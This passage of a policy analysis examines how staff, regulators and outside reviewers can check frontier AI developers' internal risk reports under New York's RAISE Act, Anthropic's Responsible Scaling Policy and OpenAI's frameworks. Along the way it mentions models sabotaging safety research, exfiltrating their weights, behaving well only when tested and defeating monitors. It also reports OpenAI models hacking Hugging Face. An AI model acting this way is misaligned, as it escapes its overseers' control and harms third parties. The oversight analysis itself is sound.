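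A developer that fails to send a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for each later violation. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent compliance audits from the start of 2027.

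The Act has two limits that matter particularly for internal use. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so coverage of a model without customers might depend on whether the company's New York staff use it. Unlike SB 53, the Act itself also does not protect employees who report violations, although an employee may well be the first to learn that a summary is false.

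The summaries will also arrive late. If wide internal use of a new model began on 24 February 2027, the developer could wait until 30 April, more than nine weeks later, to file its summary.

### A single report for all three regimes

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) proposed a standard report that a developer could submit in California, New York and the EU in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They wrote it mainly for companies' own safety teams, because the laws leave so much open. They note that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for a developer's risk plan. In Europe, the AI Act doesn't state explicitly whether it covers purely internal use, and the Code is clearer on this but covers only the companies that signed it.

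The report covers two threats. The first is a model taking harmful actions on its own initiative, such as sabotaging safety research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. The second is an employee or contractor misusing, stealing or tampering with a model, perhaps for a foreign government. For each threat, the developer presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
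|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting on its own | Results on difficult research and hacking tests; share of the company's real programming tasks it can complete; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cases of cheating on tasks; misbehaviour seen in daily use | Systems it can reach; how much of its code goes live without human review; share of known bad behaviour that monitors catch |
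| An insider misusing a model | Help it gives with weapons, compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; breaches of security rules | Number of people at each level of access; logging of use; barriers to copying weights |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to fail first, since models keep getting more capable. Arguments from opportunity depend on controls that a strong model may learn to defeat. They think developers will eventually have to rely mostly on evidence that the model is not inclined to do harm. This is also the hardest to measure, because models sometimes behave well only when tested.

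Under this proposal, a developer would first ask whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, meaning more capable, less restricted, or trained in a way that makes its aims harder to check. If so, and if its earlier safety case no longer holds, the developer would send the regulator a new one within 14 days. A quarterly report would cover small changes that accumulate. For a model that entered wide use on 24 February, a 14-day deadline counted from that day would fall on 10 March, about seven weeks before New York's. Anthropic would also have had less room to argue that the extra risk of Mythos may not have been clear on the first day, because a next-generation model's greater capability puts it in scope, whatever the company has concluded about its risk.

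Other parts of the standard would help a reader detect work a company had skipped. The developer must give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain why it left out any listed type of evidence. Delaney and colleagues point out that without that explanation, a regulator cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

One objection to the proposal is that a developer only has to argue that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available systems. That baseline rises as public models become more dangerous, so an internal model could pass the comparison while the total risk grew.

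Precautions against insiders also limit what employees could check. Delaney and colleagues want that half of the report to go to regulators in a separate confidential annex, since a description of the company's defences could guide a malicious insider. For the same reason, most staff could not be allowed to see the annex. Yet ordinary engineers could confirm or contradict many of the facts in it, such as how many people can use a version of the model without safety filters.

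### Noticing that nothing happened

A regulator can notice that a report is missing once a fixed deadline passes, but it won't discover that a record is missing from a company's files until somebody asks for it. Suppose an office oversees six developers and has the staff to inspect one company's files each year, chosen at random. A developer that has done no assessments and kept no records has a five in six chance of escaping notice in the first year, and about a 58% chance of escaping notice for three years. If all six developers owe a report every quarter, a clerk with a checklist can find the missing one within months.

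When a report is due, a company that has skipped the work must also either miss the deadline, which the regulator will see, or send a false report, which may itself be a violation in New York and California. If the rule requires only a record, the company can wait and perhaps put one together if someone ever requests it.

This advantage disappears when developers are allowed not to report. From January, DIGIT will have a list of developers and know when their summaries are due, but the words "any assessment" may let a company send nothing. The remedy is a nil return, the tax term for a filing that is due even when there is nothing to declare. Each quarter, a developer would either summarise its assessments or state that it had made none, in which case it would also list the models in internal use and explain why they needed no assessment. DIGIT could probably require this under its power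 to add reporting requirements.

In Europe, a model's launch serves the same purpose as a fixed reporting date, because the AI Office can see when a signatory has put a new model on the market without sending a report. It gets no such signal about a model that the company has not released.

Records are better than reports for judging the quality of an assessment. A summary can omit a test that the team abandoned halfway, while the original logs would show it. A regulator with access to both can cite a missing or odd report as grounds to demand the records. Europe's Code provides for both, though only weakly for internal models. New York's final Act gives the state the report but no assurance that the records still exist.

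Employees learn little from either arrangement, because they see neither the confidential report nor the regulator's request. DIGIT could change that without revealing any findings if its public list of developers included the date of each company's latest internal-use summary and the models it covered. An engineer who knew that nobody had tested one of those models could then compare a specific official claim with her own knowledge.

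## Anthropic's unredacted risk reports for staff

Anthropic lets some employees read the full text of a safety report that the public sees only in part. Neither the American state laws nor the European Code requires this access. Anthropic promises it in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, apparently the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026.

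### From draft to approval

A risk report covers every model Anthropic has released to the public and some it uses only internally. It covers an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are misalignment in high-stakes work and the automation of research and development. Any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

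Anthropic promises a report every three to six months. Each one describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The report published on 14 August 2026 had a coverage date of 15 July, the earliest allowed. It included an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Anthropic's Mythos models and which the company does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). California, New York and the EU do not require developers to publish anything about such a model.

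Under the regular cycle, a model that entered internal use on 16 July, the day after the coverage date, might not appear in a risk report until February 2027. The policy therefore requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model whose risks it has analysed publicly.

Those 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use. If the rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic had made the determination on 24 February, when wide internal use began, the analysis would have been due on 26 March, 12 days before the company announced the model. Taking another month to decide would have delayed the deadline by a month.

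Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This requirement may matter less now that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause began on 30 November and is meant to let safety and security measures keep up. During the pause, outsiders will depend more on Anthropic's own judgement of which internal models are risky enough to report.

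Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks staff to criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies this officer as Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. Amodei and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

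They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Normally neither has to approve the report, but both must if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

The written criticism would help a checker find out whether the process affected the decision. For example, the file would show if a colleague had asked for a further test and the two executives had approved the report without it. However, the policy does not guarantee staff access to the file. Under the risk-report procedure, employees can also start using a model before Anthropic finishes an assessment, but the next report must explain how the company decided to begin internal use and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

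### Four versions of one report

| Version | Who receives it | What Anthropic may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | At least 200 employees | Nothing |
| Minimally redacted | All regular-clearance staff | Especially sensitive information, even if it is material to the risk assessment |
| For external review | One or more outside organisations, which may each take different sections | Only what the law forbids Anthropic to share, or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights |
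| Public | Everyone | Text withheld for reasons such as legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy |

Until July, Anthropic promised in the policy to give the unredacted report to all regular-clearance staff. The policy's changelog gives the reason for the change: some information that is material to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share that widely, especially as the company grows. That is a reasonable security concern, but most employees may now not see some of the evidence behind the conclusions. The policy does not state how Anthropic chooses the 200 or whether any must come from outside the teams that wrote the report. If most of them helped draft it, sharing it with them adds little checking.

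An employee who compares the two versions first learns what the company removed. The table of contents in Anthropic's public report from February has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", from which an outsider learns only that an appendix exists. A regular-clearance engineer was entitled to read the appendix under the policy at the time, and could judge whether the secrecy was justified.

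She can also compare the report with her own work. The August report describes how Anthropic monitors its models. According to figures from it reproduced by rud.is (2026), a security blog, one monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, and researchers manually review about 50 suspicious cases a week. An engineer who maintains the monitor would know whether those numbers are right. In the public version, Anthropic also acknowledges that the monitoring has gaps and is simple to disable, but only the unredacted version describes the specific weaknesses. Someone who reads both can judge whether "gaps" describes those weaknesses fairly.

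Finally, she can judge whether the public could reach an informed view without the redacted text. The policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that its readers could not meaningfully assess Anthropic's conclusions. The company's leaders decide whether a report meets this definition, but the policy relies on staff to object, stating that the many employees with the unredacted report "will be in a position to raise concerns" if they think the public version is significantly redacted.

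An employee who receives the minimally redacted version might not know that text is missing from it. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and, where it can, to briefly explain why, but it makes no such promise about the staff version.

### When an outside reviewer must see the report

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly contributed a lot to the doubling, and the doubling looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

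The way Anthropic reached the threshold in November leaves the duty unclear. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

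Anthropic could therefore argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the required review does not yet apply. The policy's table of planned safeguards supports a stricter reading, since it lists external review among the measures for a company that has reached the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, which would settle the matter.

In a compulsory review, the reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer examines the reasoning and evidence, whether the redactions were justified, and whether they hide anything that underlies a disagreement. Anthropic may not restrict what the reviewer publishes, except for confidential information.

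Anthropic tried much of this arrangement in 2025. Anthropic (2025) removed some text from a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which focused on the situation in early summer. The removed text was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse a model. Anthropic gave it to METR, its technical employees and its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. It asked METR and the team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate, and published their reviews with the report. Anthropic used the same approach for its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

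The pilot shows that a developer can let a large group of staff read a sensitive assessment and still publish most of it. But only the two reviewers were explicitly asked to comment on the redactions. Ordinary engineers could read the removed text, but nobody had asked them to check it, and people tend to read a colleague's report less carefully when no one is responsible for checking it.

METR's access has varied since then. Its 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what METR received for an earlier review: a version with five passages that the public could not read, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted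 this review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including the private report and a lot of other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside reader with the same evidence can thus accept Anthropic's main conclusion and still dispute a finding that determines what the company must do next.

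The public cannot easily judge who was right. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse. Some of Anthropic's researchers know the redacted evidence at first hand and could tell whether METR's published account is fair.

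### Reporting a breach

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under her own name. She can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If her complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member, because the officer helps approve the risk reports and would otherwise receive complaints about his own decisions.

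Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct a confirmed problem, document the report and the findings, and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

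Employees will sometimes not know whether what they have seen is a violation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations, and it published the revised procedure in March, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). An engineer could ask whether switching off a monitor for a month is a violation. It probably is if Anthropic said nothing about it, because the policy requires the company to keep its practices in line with its risk reports or else track and report noteworthy changes. She would have more difficulty showing a violation if she only thought that the risk was medium and not low, because the policy requires Anthropic to explain its judgement but doesn't require that judgement to be right.

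AIWI, a whistleblowing group, points out that the channel covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote its review. AIWI also asked Anthropic to publish regular figures on the channel's use. These would show whether anyone uses it and how often investigations confirm complaints. They would not prove that the channel works, since a year without reports could mean either that compliance was good or that staff were afraid to report.

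About once a year, Anthropic must also hire a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could check that a report came out on time, that at least 200 employees received the full text and that the board got its quarterly updates. The review does not cover the quality of the risk assessments. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings, and none appear to have been published so far.

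### The lapses Anthropic has disclosed

The best public evidence about compliance still comes from Anthropic itself. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of the policy, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks named in the policy for autonomous abilities without first updating the policy, which was ambiguous on whether it had to.
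- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- The evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The late evaluations were probably the least important but also the easiest to detect, because anyone who knew the deadline and the completion date could compare them. Noticing that someone had left out a standard technique required knowledge of the tests. The engineers who ran them could have known, and so could readers of the internal report, which already disclosed the problem.

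The company said the three-day delay had allowed its teams to produce better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. It also concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. A looser deadline may well prevent rushed tests, but it also gives employees fewer clear breaches to report.

The August 2026 report disclosed a much larger failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access. An internal setting had switched off the filters and the logging, according to a Russian-language article, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic later searched the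 conversations and found no clear malicious use.

Anthropic published its February report while the filters were still off, and the report did not cover the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Access to the unredacted text could have helped only an employee who already knew how traffic on those platforms was configured, such as someone who worked on them, and who noticed that the report left them out.

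Anthropic also gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to assess the August report's honesty. According to the same Russian article, the model found the report mostly candid but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that Anthropic had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and included it in the report. Unlike readers of the public report, employees who had dealt with that incident could judge how much the omission mattered.

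### A voluntary policy and staff who own shares

Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the whole policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. He advises readers to treat it as a plan of action, not a set of commitments. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the last reduced most employees' access to the full report.

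The board must still approve changes to the policy in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. Employees should therefore never have to check the company against an outdated policy, as they might under California's 30-day rule. Outsiders learned about the cut in staff access because Anthropic had to announce it.

It is less clear whether a state could enforce the promises. The policy leaves definitions and duties under laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms appear in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, an employee could show that Anthropic had skipped a step in its Responsible Scaling Policy without showing that it had broken the framework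 California can enforce. A false public statement about catastrophic risk could still violate SB 53's separate ban on such statements, if the Act covers Anthropic.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, partly defends a weaker but more honest policy. GovAI considers it better for a company to admit its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. It values the risk reports for their transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Giving staff the unredacted reports helps with that problem only if employees are willing to contradict their employer.

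Many of these employees have a financial reason not to report a serious flaw. Anthropic employees commonly own shares in the company, which raised more than $81 billion in its stock-market debut on 19 November at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. An engineer who reported a serious flaw just before the sale could have reduced her own wealth and her colleagues'. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but sets no similar condition for the 200 employees.

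Employees who own shares don't always gain from staying silent, since a concealed problem that later causes a disaster could cost shareholders far more than an early correction. A wide readership also helps, because only one of the 200 readers needs to object, and she can do so anonymously. The stock-market listing adds some outside pressure. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus that it had met its research threshold, and American securities law can make a company liable to investors for material misstatements there. An employee who knows that such a statement is false has evidence of a possible breach of securities law, which is more serious than a breach of a voluntary policy.

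## OpenAI's internal reviews and its two frameworks

OpenAI promises its staff less detail than Anthropic does, but the promise covers every employee. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on severe risks, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the internal safety reviewers' recommendations. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be current. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to satisfy regulators, which does not include the promise to employees.

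### From test results to a launch decision

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model rated High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a model rated Critical opens a new route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

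The review covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents used only inside the company, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. It has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research, such as a laboratory study by outsiders.
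3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or finds the safeguards inadequate.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

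The group only advises. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership may decide without the group, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board committee does not have to review a launch or approve it in advance. An executive might therefore comply with the framework even if they launched a model before the group had finished its review, but not if they skipped the tests.

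OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to record why the chief executive followed or rejected the group's advice. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, but that promise may never apply to a model that stays inside the company. The records for such a model could include the group's advice but not whether it affected the chief executive's decision.

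*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not stated how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

### What an employee can ask for

The staff-access clause, a single sentence, lets employees request and receive a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, "subject to certain limits for highly sensitive information".

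The recommendation is probably the most useful part. If an engineer learns that the group asked for two more weeks of testing, and she knows the model launched three days later, she can infer that someone overruled the group or went ahead without it. Anthropic's policy does not guarantee most employees access to the criticism its executives received.

OpenAI's reply can also be evidence of whether a Capabilities Report exists. If nobody wrote one, OpenAI has nothing to summarise and must admit this, refuse the request or make something up. California's confidential filings do not give the state the same evidence, because an empty quarter can have an innocent explanation.

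The exception weakens both uses. OpenAI does not define "highly sensitive", name the person who decides or promise to tell the employee that the summary leaves something out. An employee who is refused a report because it is too sensitive can't tell whether it is dangerous to share or doesn't exist. The exception is also most likely to apply to an unreleased model with unusual hacking ability, for which a check would matter most. OpenAI could fix much of this by disclosing the dates of the report and the recommendation even when it withholds their contents.

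An employee also has to know that a model exists before she can ask about it, and she may not know if the project is closely held. OpenAI sets no deadline for its answer. She receives only a summary, so unlike the 200 or more readers of Anthropic's unredacted report, she cannot check it against the full report.

An employee who suspects a violation can use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. The framework commits OpenAI to tracking reports, investigating them appropriately and correcting substantiated problems. Unlike Anthropic's framework, it does not commit the company to updating the board regularly on these reports.

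### A separate framework for regulators

OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The document is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said it included practices beyond current legal requirements.

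The newer document is broader in some ways. It uses California's lower threshold for harm and adds two risks, manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model. Its highest level for cyberattacks is worded almost the same as the older document's Critical level.

The framework is narrower on internal use. OpenAI applies it to models released outside the company, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI does not explain which cases. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. For example, an employee using an internal model to plan a biological attack would be a risk from internal use even if the model did not evade oversight.

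A court could find that coverage inadequate. OpenAI could answer that its definition of risk includes harm from developing and using a model, and that the document lets it approve a model for internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable. The scope also matters for the confidential summaries, because a company that commits to fewer assessments may have fewer to report.

Much of the language would also be hard to enforce. For example, risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, and OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. The company's legal department oversees updates, and SB 53 gives it little reason to use firmer language.

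### Which broken promises would break the law

Breaching the Frontier Governance Framework could violate SB 53, while breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework appears to violate only company policy. The table shows how this distinction applies to the main promises.

| Promise | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Likely status of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
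| Test a covered model before deployment | Yes | Yes | Violation of SB 53 |
| Withhold deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes | Yes | Violation of SB 53 |
| Record why the remaining risk is acceptable | In the Safeguards Report, for models that cross a threshold | Yes, for models in scope | Violation of SB 53 |
| Protect against misalignment in large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Yes, though OpenAI disputes when this applies | No specific promise | Company policy |
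| Halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Yes | No specific promise | Company policy |
| Give employees a summary on request | Yes | No | Company policy |
| Follow the roles of the advisory group, leadership and board committee | Yes | Refers readers to the older document for "additional detail" | Unclear |

The last row is unclear. A court that interpreted SB 53 liberally might treat the procedure as part of the legal framework, but OpenAI could reply that it was only telling readers where to find background. Employees probably gain nothing from the reference either way, because it is to the appendix on decision-making and the staff-access clause is elsewhere in the document.

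A breach of company policy can still have legal consequences. OpenAI could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it announced that the advisory group had approved a model's safeguards when the group had never met. In the November lawsuit, the Attorney General also alleges breaches of internal policies.

An employee therefore needs to know which document contains the promise she thinks OpenAI broke. If she discovers that nobody recorded why a released model's risks were acceptable, she has evidence that OpenAI may have violated state law. If OpenAI ignores her request for a summary, her complaint is about company policy, even though she may have needed that summary to find the more serious breach.

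### The pledge of computing power

OpenAI has faced disputes over its safety promises since before either document took its present form. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. The sources spoke anonymously, at a time when OpenAI bound departing staff with strict confidentiality agreements.

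Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike's posts that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That summer he restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This differed from the original pledge, which was to devote a share of the computing power secured by July 2023 to research on aligning superintelligence, although OpenAI had said it expected many teams to contribute. "Safety efforts" could also include work on current products.

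Even the original wording did not specify how OpenAI would spread the computing power over the four years. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, it would have had to provide 20 for the research, but it could have provided one in the first year and most of the rest in the fourth. One of Fortune's sources also said that the company had never made clear how it would calculate the figure.

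Outsiders could learn the percentage and the period from the announcement, but only insiders could reveal that managers had refused the team's requests. Those refusals were strong evidence that the team lacked the computing power it had been led to expect, but weaker evidence of a breach, because only ten months of the four-year pledge had passed. Showing a breach would also have required knowing how much computing power OpenAI had secured by the starting date and how much other teams had used on the same problem. The staff who allocate processors might know both. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an accounting. If OpenAI had pledged a stated amount per year to a named team, any member of that team could have checked the pledge against a usage log.

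### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

The second dispute was about the wording of the Preparedness Framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use.

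The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI had not yet published its second framework, and the group treated the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a task such as an entire cyberattack without human direction. Its tests and its experts, including the advisory group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on approximate ones.

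OpenAI's public framework has a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", appears in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading is possible, because the safeguards are meant to address the risks described beside them. But in an appendix, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments that can show its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a Safeguards Report to meet the requirement, instead of treating lack of autonomy as an exemption. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

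The public evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. The model completed 80% of the simulated network attacks in one set of tests, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The model could have improved and still fallen short of the threshold. OpenAI's different standards of caution are harder to explain. It assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no definitive way to measure it.

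Outsiders did not know when large-scale internal use had begun, what the autonomy tests had found or whether OpenAI had some of the disputed safeguards in place anyway. They also did not know when the company had adopted its interpretation. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if the advisory group had applied that interpretation in a recommendation before the launch than if someone had come up with it while drafting the system card. An employee could have asked for a summary of that recommendation under the staff-access clause, and a dated copy might have shown whether the interpretation came before the launch.

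The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty over the release appears to be public. In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project renewed the criticism. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports his argument that a model able to carry out that attack clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack was a good reason to ask about safeguards on the July models, but it did not show that the older February model had the same ability.

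In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing and close monitoring as the company's approach to internal deployment, which may make the disputed condition less important in future.

### The first model rated Critical

Several experts also told Nolan that the models behind the July attack seemed to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but thought this could be disputed, because one test for that level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question directly but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

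The same promise soon became relevant to another model, Astra, which was not involved in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under the new controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

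OpenAI's framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the necessary safeguards, which could happen well before it finishes installing them. Outsiders can see that some work on Astra continued, but they can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise because it has not published the date when it finished the specification. The staff who wrote the new security standards would know whether they had finished it before that work went ahead.

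Outsiders can also check OpenAI's statement in the Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI apparently rated Astra Critical under the old version, two weeks after announcing that it would "evolve" the framework. This broke no commitment, because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, but the update would have been the natural place to define what a halt involves.

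OpenAI's August changes include a rule that employees could check more easily. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An engineer on call would know whether a flagged training run had continued for more than an hour after the alert. But OpenAI announced the rule in a blog post. Unless it adds the rule to its Frontier Governance Framework, breaking the rule would probably not violate SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow that framework.

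## Privacy and security reviews imposed on Twitter and Facebook

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, imposed private process requirements on technology companies long before any state regulated frontier AI. Its orders required Twitter and Facebook to run security or privacy programmes and have outside firms assess them. The assessments stayed largely confidential. Employees of both companies later alleged serious failures. Because breaking an FTC order is itself a violation, they did not have to work out whether a promise was legally binding, as OpenAI's staff did.

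### How an order works

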